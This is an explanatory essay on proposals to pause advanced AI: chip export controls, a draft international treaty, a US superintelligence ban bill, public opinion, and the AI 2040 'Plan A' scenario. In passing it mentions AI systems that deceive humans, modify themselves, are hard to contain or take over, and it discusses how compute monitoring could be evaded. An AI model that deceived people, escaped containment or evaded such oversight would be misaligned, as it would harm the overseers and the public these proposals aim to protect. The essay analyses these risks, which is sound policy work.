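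The export controls have been politically unstable, even though they require no foreign government's consent. Between January 2025 and November 2026, the United States issued a worldwide rule and abandoned it, blocked and then permitted sales of the H20, suspended its affiliates rule, opened the way for H200 sales, and then tightened access again. The tightening came days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in a scandal that drew attention to chip sales to Megaspeed. Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's view that the scandal was influencing the administration's policy. A safety policy that depended on such events could be quickly reversed.

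Many people doubt that a pause would survive a change of government or a trade negotiation. The chip controls are good evidence for that doubt, and equally good evidence against relying on chip controls for long. Some changes to the controls also have lasting effects, since chips sold while the rules are lenient keep working after they tighten. An agreement to pause could be more stable than the controls if each side feared that the other would resume development, or less stable because either side could end it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether such agreements are politically feasible can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance. If so, work on inspection tools would also make governments more willing to agree.

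A statute would protect the export controls better than a BIS rule, because a later administration could not repeal a statute by itself. The Chip Security Act would make location checks a statutory requirement. But it lets the Commerce Department choose the method and requires reliable checks only "to the maximum extent practicable", so a future administration could leave the law in place and require very little of the companies.

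## The draft treaty and the US bill to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), published in November 2025 by four researchers at MIRI, drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until somebody could build it safely. The researchers think this might take decades. The treaty would use many of the same tools as the American export controls, but to hold every country back rather than to keep the United States ahead.

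### What the draft treaty would ban

The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using existing models. The upper limit is low by current standards. GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as the limit allows, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

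Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 of them would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. Someone cheating with a permitted number of chips could therefore do very little, as long as training methods stayed the same.

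Like any cap on training, this one would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after five years 16 chips could do in about a week what would take them five years today. A single invention can also cut the computation needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

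For this reason the treaty would also ban some research, including work on more capable general AI and work that would make violations harder to detect. It would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Inspectors would also look for unapproved methods in the medium-sized training runs the treaty allows.

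The treaty would be governed by an Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Intelligence and police agencies would find existing chips, officials would track new ones from the factory, and inspectors would have continuing access to monitored sites. Satellites can find a cluster of about 10,000 H100 chips if nobody hides it, but the treaty's limit is about 600 times smaller. For clusters too small for satellites to find, enforcement would depend on sales records, informants and surprise inspections.

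The coalition would deny chips and chip-making equipment to countries that did not join, and use diplomacy and sanctions against anyone caught working towards superintelligence. If these failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. This wording seems to allow sabotage or military force, which would be a serious matter if the offender had nuclear weapons.

Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say the political will to adopt it does not exist. In the product introduced earlier, they rate P(it works | the actors try) high and P(the actors try) low. They propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and adding the stricter rules in stages as support grows.

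The claim that a treaty would be sufficient even if it let people keep using existing models is probably weaker now than when it was made. It assumes that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous to run or can substantially automate AI research. A year later, METR estimated that AI was already responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, and employees of two companies described internal models that were hard to contain. Such a treaty would now have to deal with these models.

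### The bills in Congress

No government backs the draft treaty. The closest proposal in a legislature is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. An earlier bill, which Sanders announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and introduced on 25 March, was cruder. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would halt construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. It would not restrict training in existing data centres, and the halt would end when Congress passed that law, whether or not AI had become safer.

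According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by sponsors Sanders and Casar, the September bill would permanently ban AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

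The draft treaty limits computation, which inspectors can count but is only a rough guide to danger. The bill instead bans dangerous abilities, so enforcing it depends on tests that can detect them. It also bans any system with even one "precursor" trait. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these traits include deceiving humans, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and modifying the system's own functions.

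*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that this list also includes the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and that the sponsors' own press release credits today's models with automating research. Read literally, the bill would therefore make it a crime to possess models that companies already have, which the draft treaty would let them keep. The sponsors may intend something milder, since their summary has the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but a company facing criminal penalties would want to know which reading was right.

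The bill applies only within the United States, though it would direct the government to seek international agreements. Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is not much time to set up a department and write its rules, let alone negotiate with China.

The bill has not advanced since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). On 2 December Sanders gave a Senate speech calling AI a national emergency, which had no legal effect because only the president can declare one. The bill's prospects have improved somewhat, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democratic committee chairs will decide which bills get hearings and votes. But most bills need 60 votes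 to pass the Senate. President Trump also opposes slowing AI down and could veto anything that passed, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

According to Reason, Casar is also considering a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans. The bill would need to define recursive self-improvement, a term the September bill uses once without defining.

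### What voters say and what they have voted for

Many polls show that Americans are uneasy about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll, published on 8 October 2026, in which 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". A week earlier, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

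Fewer polls have asked about stopping superintelligence. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults, and 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for that position. The 64% also includes both people who want a permanent ban and people who would accept development after proof of safety, and respondents did not have to say who would judge that proof. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. A politician could cite these polls to support anything from a safety standard to a ban.

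None of these polls shows how much people would give up to get the policies they support. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, but most also rated growing the economy and limiting environmental harm as highly important. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them, as a government considering a pause must. Few respondents thought either party was better at handling AI, so the issue gave voters little reason to switch parties.

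Once a pause began, supporters might also see their pension funds fall or a promised medicine delayed, and companies would pay for advertisements to remind them. If, hypothetically, a quarter of the 64% who think AI is moving too fast then changed their minds, 48% would be left, so the majority could disappear even if most of its members kept their view. Support could instead grow if a pause turned out to be painless or a serious accident happened first.

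Voting in a binding referendum is a better sign of commitment than answering a pollster. On 3 November 2026 communities in ten states voted on 41 measures about data centres, and the industry lost all but one, as Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports. Ohio had 21 of them. Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities approved outright bans, and four more banned data centres that use over 25 megawatts. Some of the measures elsewhere were only advisory. (Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, gives a higher count, 46 of 47.)

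Those voters gave up possible jobs and tax revenue, so they were willing to bear at least some costs to oppose the projects. But their reasons were mostly local. Trapnell mentions water, electricity, land and noise, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, describes anger over utility costs and pollution. Developers can build a rejected data centre in the next county and train the same models there. Even a site just under the 25-megawatt limit could hold roughly 25,000 H100s, enough to reach the draft treaty's upper threshold in a little over a day.

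The votes show that opposition to AI companies can win elections, and Sanders treats them as support for his cause. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made data centres central to his Senate campaign and won. But a coalition united by concern about electricity bills might break up if the companies offered to pay those bills. Anyone who counts these votes as support for banning superintelligence should also expect opponents to count every future vote for a data centre as support for racing to build it.

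Public support for racing ahead is also limited. Slightly fewer than half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll rated competing with China as highly important. Critics often ask whether voters would accept the drawbacks of a pause, but seldom whether they would accept those of continued AI development, such as lost jobs. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that he could picture driverless trucks on the motorway all day and night.

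### Companies, the White House and China

The industry is divided. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, opposed the March moratorium. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers* quotes the group's warning that a halt would limit internet capacity, eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and take billions from local budgets. The group's members would lose business, so the figures need checking, but any serious moratorium would eliminate some jobs and reduce tax revenue.

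On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI urged the UN Security Council to set safeguards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Both had already called for slower development (ABC News, 2026, *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday*). An OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer went further and endorsed the Sanders bill (Associated Press, 2026, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*). Casar said, though, that some people in the industry objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Their objection is reasonable, but it is also convenient for a company that doubts such an agreement will ever be reached.

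The White House rejects both the pause and the agreement. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global governance. The same week, Trump said "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

China's government has called for more international governance of AI. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. China's support for shared rules does not mean it would agree to a halt, especially since it is behind and might hope the rules would restrain the leading country. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement involved no inspections and required neither side to give up anything it was known to want, so it is weak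 evidence about whether they would accept a treaty that included inspections and required such sacrifices.

### Three games that look alike from outside

Whether such governments could agree depends partly on what each wants. One writer on an AI safety forum sorts the players by which of three game-theory situations they think they are in. In a stag hunt, everyone does best if everyone stops, and each player races only out of fear that the others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player would rather everyone stopped than everyone raced, but would most like to race alone. In a deadlock, a player would rather everyone raced than everyone stopped.

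The differences are easier to see with numbers. Those below are invented, and a higher number means that the player likes the outcome more.

| Outcome for one player | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| It races and the other stops | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| It stops and the other races | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other player stops. In the stag hunt, stopping is worth 4p + (1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so stopping is better when *p* is above one half. Inspections help by making each side more confident that the other has stopped, and no punishment is necessary.

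In the prisoner's dilemma, a player gains one point by cheating on a partner who has stopped, however much it trusts that partner. A treaty must therefore make the expected penalty for cheating greater than one point. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *q* and the penalty is *L* points, *qL* must be greater than 1, so better inspections allow milder penalties. With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than five points, which is more than the difference between the best and worst outcomes in the table.

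A player in a deadlock does not want the agreement even if everyone keeps to it, so neither confidence in the others nor inspections will persuade it. One such player is enough to prevent a pause. Even if the others see a stag hunt, and would pause if everyone else did, they will expect that player to race and so will race too.

Amodei and Altman sound like players in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Scher and colleagues say that Elon Musk joined the race because he believed it would happen even without him, which also fits either game. Trump's remark about winning sounds more like a deadlock. But public statements are poor evidence, because a government that intends to race gains by sounding cooperative, and one that would accept a deal may talk tough before negotiations. China's calls for cooperation are consistent with all three games.

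The game a player sees depends largely on what it expects from superintelligence. Leaders see a prize if they expect superintelligence to obey whoever builds it, but a race that nobody can win if they expect it to escape control. Scher and colleagues believe world leaders would find the political will if they understood the danger. In effect, they expect deadlock players to realize they are in a stag hunt. This is possible, but some leaders may understand the argument and still disagree with it, as many AI researchers do.

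### Whether asking for a pause makes things worse

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that campaigning for a moratorium would leave a worse political climate for AI safety. If he is right, a failed campaign would set back other safety efforts as well as waste its supporters' time. Politicians might associate all safety rules with a demand they have already rejected, or the AI industry might organise against a moratorium as a threat to its existence and then use the same lobbyists against much milder laws.

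Events in autumn 2026 give his argument mixed support. Trump was denouncing a "globalist scheme to control" AI, so hostility to one kind of regulation may well be spreading to others. But a radical bill can also make a moderate one look reasonable. Roll Call reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously and then asked for a more measured approach. Moderate regulation was also advancing in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom ordered faster implementation of a state law on independent oversight of AI companies a few days before the bill appeared. Alarming incidents at AI companies that summer could explain all of this, even if the campaign for a pause had no effect.

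Leicht's concern applies to other strategies too. Companies that promise to pause and later drop the promise, as several have, may teach politicians that safety commitments mean little. An alignment programme that announces success too early could also make it harder to pass a law that is still needed.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these risks to a wide audience, lists ways a pause could go wrong. A critic replied that most of them describe failed pauses. That reply rebuts the claim that a pause would be bad even if everyone kept to it, but anyone deciding whether to attempt a pause still has to consider that the attempt might fail. Defenders of alignment research could equally say that an AI system that turns on its makers is merely a case of failed alignment.

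The distinction is still useful because different failures have different remedies. If careless developers keep going while careful ones stop, the pause has failed from the start, and wider membership or better inspections would help. If a pause holds for ten years and then ends abruptly, the accumulated chips can produce the sudden jump that people in the 2023 debate feared. The problem then is how the pause ended, so the remedy is to limit chip production or lift the restrictions gradually. If a pause never ends, or needs an oppressive regulator to keep it going, stronger enforcement would make the problem worse.

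Most critics of an immediate pause would accept one later, if danger became obvious. Michael Dickens, who writes about AI risk and supports a pause, argues that stopping later is harder than stopping now. Scher and colleagues give several reasons to agree. Nobody can reliably predict when AI will acquire dangerous abilities, so a plan to stop just in time may act too late. By then, more chips will be in more places, and governments may have built secret data centres. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, a ban on training is no longer enough.

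These are reasons to expect that P(it works | the actors try) will fall. But P(the actors try) may rise as people see more of what AI can do. Suppose that this year there is a 5% chance that governments seriously attempt a pause, and a 60% chance that they succeed if they do. The chance of a successful pause is then 3%. If in two years the figures are 15% and 30%, it rises to 4.5%, even though an attempt is half as likely to succeed. If the chance of an attempt less than doubled over those two years, a successful pause would become less likely.

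In the year after the draft treaty appeared, a senator introduced a ban and the heads of two leading laboratories asked the UN for limits, but models also became more capable and more of them helped with AI research. Supporters of a pause can ask Congress to act this year and, if it refuses, ask again in two years, with better inspection tools if somebody has built them by then. Asking early is a mistake only if a refusal makes the later request less likely to succeed, which is what Leicht fears.

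### Putting the same questions to the supporters of a pause

Supporters of a pause often complain that critics compare a messy treaty with an imaginary alignment success, but they can make the opposite mistake. Scher and colleagues write that alignment research has made little progress and call it "prima facie unlikely" that early human-level systems would be aligned, or that people could get useful work from misaligned ones. A critic could write much the same about a superintelligence treaty, which no government has signed and few have discussed. Yet Scher and colleagues expect political will to follow once leaders understand the danger, and don't express similar hope that understanding will produce an alignment method.

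The treaty would need very capable governments. Intelligence agencies would have to search for clusters as small as 17 chips and track thousands of researchers without harassing them. The United States recently had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. It could hire more, and a treaty would presumably bring a much larger budget, but OpenAI's Superalignment team also had a large budget on paper. Anyone who wouldn't count on OpenAI to deliver the chips it promised that team has similar reason to doubt that Congress would pay for inspectors every year for decades.

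The treaty would also have to survive many US presidents and changes of leadership in Beijing, but American policy on chip exports to China reversed several times in two years. Scher and colleagues list covert state projects and countries outside the agreement as threats, and say it is hard to predict how well the safeguards would work. Leaders might eventually have to choose between trusting a treaty that someone could be breaking and leaving it to build superintelligence themselves.

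They are less even-handed about acceptable risk. They argue against continued development on the grounds that a 10% chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable in any other field of public safety. But a treaty also leaves some risk. If continued development carries a 10% risk, and there is an even chance that the treaty collapses and the race resumes on the same terms, the remaining risk is at least 5%, still far above what a nuclear regulator would allow. No available strategy meets the nuclear standard, so it is more useful to compare 10% with 5%, and on that comparison the treaty might well be the better choice.

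Their treatment of authoritarianism is a better model. They admit that registers of chips and researchers could help an oppressive government, but they expect that without the registers, between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence, with little public oversight. They compare two imperfect futures and explain why they prefer one, even if their forecast can be doubted.

The treaty's weakest point may be its conditions for ending the pause. Governments would lift the restrictions only after years of demonstrated success in alignment, a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong protections against misuse. The plan therefore depends on alignment research eventually succeeding. That is consistent with pessimism about alignment today if researchers mainly lack time. If the problem is unsolvable, or if researchers can only learn what they need from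 models above the limit, the extra decades would postpone the danger and let people live longer, but would not produce a safe superintelligence.

The Sanders bill avoids this difficulty by making its ban on superintelligence permanent, so progress in alignment research would not automatically lift it. Its pause on other advanced AI would end once the new department had rules in place. Those rules could be good or bad, and the department would have to use the same unfinished tests as the companies to judge whether a system was safe.

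## AI 2040 Plan A and the charge of naivety

The draft treaty would hold AI back until researchers had solved alignment, but it leaves open how they would do that. The AI Futures Project tried to fill that gap with *AI 2040*, a scenario it spent most of a year on and released on 9 July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030, and researchers use the extra decade to learn how to make it safe. Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the scenario, and they call this course Plan A and "the least bad plan we currently know of".

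Many readers thought Plan A was naive about politics or dangerous to freedom. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected their objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) and replied that the critics were comparing the plan with a future in which AI develops at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong.

### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, summarises the 90-page scenario year by year. The turning point comes in 2029, when a new American president proposes a joint regime to China and China accepts. Neither side trusts the other, so they begin with crude measures that are easy to check. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, each country sends inspectors to the other's sites, and all new training stops. Companies may keep running existing models on machines fitted with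 devices that would reveal any training. By the end of the year, most of the world has joined.

Research restarts in 2030. The two governments control the supply of new chips and send them only to licensed data centres that both can audit. Private companies still train and sell models, but a rule called total research transparency requires them to publish nearly everything about how they do it. Customers' conversations stay private. Companies can now copy one another's methods, so dozens of them in many countries catch up with the leaders. Both governments raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate. Because governments can switch off a data centre but cannot withdraw a published idea, they favour progress from bigger training runs over progress from better algorithms.

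In Plan A, AI matches the best human experts in every field by 2035, and the limit on AI capabilities stops rising. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment under heavy guard. Around 2040, regulators become satisfied that the AIs are trustworthy and allow a careful advance to superintelligence.

AI 2040 Plan A also plans for the deal to collapse. To prevent an overhang from chips built while the deal held, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where each would be exposed to the other's forces. If the deal broke down, each side would destroy its own chips rather than let the rival seize them, which AI 2040 Plan A calls mutually assured compute destruction.

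### Where the figures come from

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of the scenario, gives three figures that the deal depends on. The two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, the technology for monitoring data centres would be ready in one to two years, and a project using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

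The main text puts the hidden share slightly lower, at no more than about 1%. According to Hamamoto, companies that bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s make the first declarations. Within a year, officials have accounted for every company with more than 0.001% of the world's computing power, or about 2,800 H100s. They cannot trace about 1% of sales to a location, mostly because smugglers kept no records or owners retired the chips. Satellite images later reveal half of these chips, and both governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who reports the rest.

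This looks optimistic given today's records. Koopmanschap and Barten thought that about a million of roughly 20 million chips, or 5%, might be unaccounted for. But if 2,800 H100s are 0.001% of the total, the world would have about 280 million of them by then, and a million would be less than 0.4% of that. The figure in AI 2040 Plan A is therefore plausible for 2029 if the chip supply grows as fast as the paper projects and officials track nearly every new chip. It would be far too low for a deal signed this year.

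If 1.5% of 280 million H100s stayed hidden, somebody who gathered those 4.2 million chips in one place could pass a cap of 10²⁷ operations in about a week. Plan A tolerates this because it expects the open projects to stay far ahead of any secret one.

The third figure is therefore the most important and the least certain. One reader asked why a secret project would need ten years to make the progress that takes about one year in the authors' account of an unrestricted race. Part of the answer is that the project would have less computing power. If progress depended only on computing power, a project with a hundredth of the chips would need a century to do a year's work, but the methods that everyone else had to publish would shorten that considerably. A decade is thus a reasonable guess, though *Additional research for Plan A* says that many on the team had different intuitions about secret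 projects and that substantial uncertainty remains. A reply in the discussion of Mowshowitz's post says that large breakthroughs that work with far less computing power than the leaders use seem to be rare. But if another invention as large as the transformer shortened the work in proportion, ten years would become less than a year and a half.

Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the first monitoring devices would cost less than $10 billion in total and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that AI 2040's own assessment lists core parts of the work, including physical inspection and large-scale monitoring, as not started or not on track. Both can be right, because the technology would take one to two years once somebody made a serious effort. In an early version of AI 2040,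 the two countries agreed to a pause before anyone had built the means to verify it. Its authors noticed the problem while writing and added a crash programme.

The timetable has since become a bigger problem. Plan A sets its deal in 2029 because, in its default scenario, AI research becomes fully automated in 2030. In November the same group forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027. If that is right, monitoring devices begun today would be ready at about the same time as the danger or a year after it, and a deal in 2029 would be too late. By July Kokotajlo already thought that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, an approach that needs only one government to begin. He argues that Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that slowing the Americans would slow both.

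### Plans B, C, D and S

Plan A has four main rivals. Greenblatt (2025) had already sorted a similar set of plans by the political will each would need. For *AI 2040*, Lifland estimated how each would turn out if someone attempted it from early 2029, and five of the authors estimated how likely each was to happen. The table uses the figures Hamamoto reports.

| Plan | What happens | No AI takeover | Great future | Odds of happening |
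|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to a verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and spends its lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by law | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Companies race, with at least 1% of resources on safety | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
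| S | Governments halt frontier development for years | no estimate | no estimate | no separate estimate |

Lifland was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but confident that Plan A beats B, C and D. He asked the same questions about each plan and acknowledged that even his favourite, Plan A, leaves a 28% chance that AI takes over. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. But these estimates come from the people who designed Plan A, and they disagree widely. For Plan D, Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover and Greenblatt gives 55%, a difference about as large as the one between Plans A and D in Lifland's table.

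AI 2040 gives no numbers for Plan S, the closest competitor to Plan A. Like the draft treaty, Plan S would ban large training runs and research into better algorithms but leave existing models in use. AI 2040 is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be better than Plan A, but ranks it lower mainly because it expects the agreement to break down. Researchers would have learned less about alignment from AI that had not advanced, and the race would resume with little gained from the delay. One author, replying to a reader, added that a secret project with 100,000 chips matters little while open projects keep advancing but could win if everyone else has stopped.

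The strength of the main reason depends on when a deal would be likely to fail. One author puts the risk that it collapses or becomes seriously impaired at 35–40% within five years, and Friedman cites the project's own estimate of about 48% within ten. If both estimates are right, a deal that survived its first five years would have about a one-in-six chance of failing in the next five. That supports Plan A's goal of getting useful work out of AI early, but it also suggests that a halt that survived those first five years might last quite a long time.

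A late collapse would be more dangerous under Plan A than under a shutdown. If the deal failed in 2037, the race would resume from systems as good as the best human experts, with vastly more chips than today, whereas the collapse of a shutdown would leave everyone with roughly the models they had when it began. Plan A relies on the vulnerable data centres to remove this danger. Friedman thinks the data centres could add to it, because a government that feared losing its chips might seize or destroy the other side's during a false alarm.

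*AI 2040* acknowledges that Plan S is also simpler. Officials would have to enforce one rule, while Plan A requires them to judge whether each new increase in capability is safe. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic raised Plan A's lack of decision procedures. An *AI 2040* author replied that beyond open research and the threat to the data centres, countries would have to "muddle through" case by case.

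### What the scenario assumes and what it predicts

The sympathetic review *Plan A by AI 2040* places the scenario "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty". Alexander explains that the United States makes wise choices because the authors decided it would, but every other country has to behave believably and will cheat if it would benefit. The authors say they recommend carrying out Plan A and predict what would follow from it.

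The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan before publication, criticised this approach in the essay *Selective Optimism*. As Mowshowitz describes it, Ngo regards Plan A as an optimistic forecast in which readers cannot easily tell the goals from the parts included for realism. Ngo also wanted a slower handover to AI, no dates, and less emphasis on a race with China. He doubted that AI would spread through the economy as fast as the plan assumes. Larsen replied that a supplement separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones. On China, he said that people in Washington already think in terms of a race and that a plan has to acknowledge this.

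The supplement is apparently *Plan A Assumptions*. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team says it wrote the supplement partly to clarify what is description and what is recommendation. The team wishes it had done this better, but considers the difficulty inherent in the format. Readers of the main story still have to consult a separate document to learn which events the team believes in.

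A recommendation can reasonably assume that the person it addresses will follow it, just as a doctor can give advice that the patient may ignore. In the product introduced earlier, Plan A can therefore set P(the actor tries) to 1 for the United States. It cannot also set P(it works | the actor tries) to 1, and Friedman argues that it comes close to doing so by giving each country the other's strengths. In the plan, the US president quickly brings private laboratories into line, arranges inspections and binds the country for a decade, although Congress, the courts, the states and the companies could each obstruct this. China, meanwhile, becomes unusually open to outside auditors.

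Some of what the plan expects from other countries is also hard to believe. AI 2040 Plan A says it would be "surprisingly easy" to get the rest of the world to join. One reader could not imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, however good the economics. Mowshowitz thinks enough money would persuade them. But in November 2026 American voters rejected data centres that did not even belong to a foreign rival.

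The economic forecast also helps explain why voters support the deal in the scenario. The American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and fees on chips and robots fund a dividend that reaches about $1 million a year for every adult by 2035. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, doubts that any realistic scenario would include such growth. Mowshowitz replies that slower growth would leave the main recommendations unchanged. That is true of chip tracking and open research, but voters who had lost their jobs and received a much smaller dividend would have less reason to keep supporting the deal.

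Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, complains that so much detail can create a false sense of coherence. The team answers that detail exposed inconsistencies in its drafts. A long story helps its writers find mistakes, but it can also make a chain of guesses seem more likely to readers than it is once the probabilities of the guesses are multiplied together.

### Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

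AI 2040 Plan A predicts that China would accept an enforced tie mainly because it is losing the race to superintelligence. If the United States won, China might be at its mercy, so a tie would be better for it. China also has its own reasons to fear mass unemployment and AI that nobody controls.

Friedman accepts that both countries could reasonably fear uncontrolled AI, but says that a common danger does not settle which of them ends up stronger. Open research and time to catch up would attract Beijing, and Washington might refuse for the same reason. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Another critic in Mowshowitz's collection thinks China might accept equality but would reject any treaty that made American superiority permanent. The scenario falls awkwardly between equality and permanent American superiority. Chinese companies get everyone's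 algorithms, so they match American companies in methods, but China has a lasting disadvantage in hardware because the agreed division of computing power and robots gives it 20%, the United States 35% and the rest of the world 45%. If Friedman is right that no division would satisfy both governments, they are in the deadlock described earlier, which better inspections cannot break.

"AI 2040 Plan A" expects Chinese leaders to change their minds as they come to appreciate the stakes. Friedman objects that those leaders might understand the argument and still prefer weaker AI that they control. Scher and colleagues relied on a similar change of mind for their treaty. Neither proposal shows what a government would do if it understood the danger and still wanted to win.

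Recent diplomacy gives the sceptics some support. NCAFP (2026), an American foreign policy think tank, judged in May that Beijing would not offer enough for a bigger deal because it expected Washington to return to competition eventually. Opposition in Congress and the bureaucracy would probably restrain the Trump administration as well. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade* expected small economic agreements in 2026 but no "grand bargain". But AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argued that Trump's fondness for deals might create openings to cooperate on AI safety. These assessments concern today's leaders, whereas Plan A is set under a different president, after several frightening incidents. Beijing would still have the same doubts about that president's successor, with good reason, given the reversals in American chip policy since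 January 2025.

Mowshowitz replies that agreements often look impossible until somebody signs them, and that few people in January 2020 would have predicted lockdowns or trillions of dollars in cash payments. Politics can change that fast, but a list of surprising agreements leaves out the proposals that looked impossible and were never agreed to.

AI 2040 mostly agrees with the sceptics about the odds. It gives Plan A a 3–15% chance, and Kokotajlo gives 5–20% for Plan A or something like it. Objecting that the plan will never happen is therefore a weak criticism of the forecast, though it might be a good reason to work on something else. Greenblatt answers that partial versions would still help, because verification and openness achieve a lot even if the rest of the plan fails. This argument is easier to defend for chip tracking, which one government can start and which also helps enforce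 export controls, than for open research, which would make the leading companies give up their secrets whether or not a slowdown followed.

### Whether the controls are authoritarian

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that Plan A is meant to prevent tyranny but thinks its proposals would produce it. He says the restrictions violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and limit government searches. Krier objects more specifically that the plan would give states monitoring devices on data-centre networks and the power to shut down most training, while its inspections would catch a country that broke the deal but not officials who abused their powers.

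The team replies that the American government already has most of these powers. It can look inside data centres, commandeer a company under the Defense Production Act and use export controls to block a model's release. Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see much of what only officials can see now, and it would leave the companies in private hands. In the discussion below the response to Krier, one author conceded that the plan would involve governments more than they are now, which is a downside for anyone who expects them to do harm.

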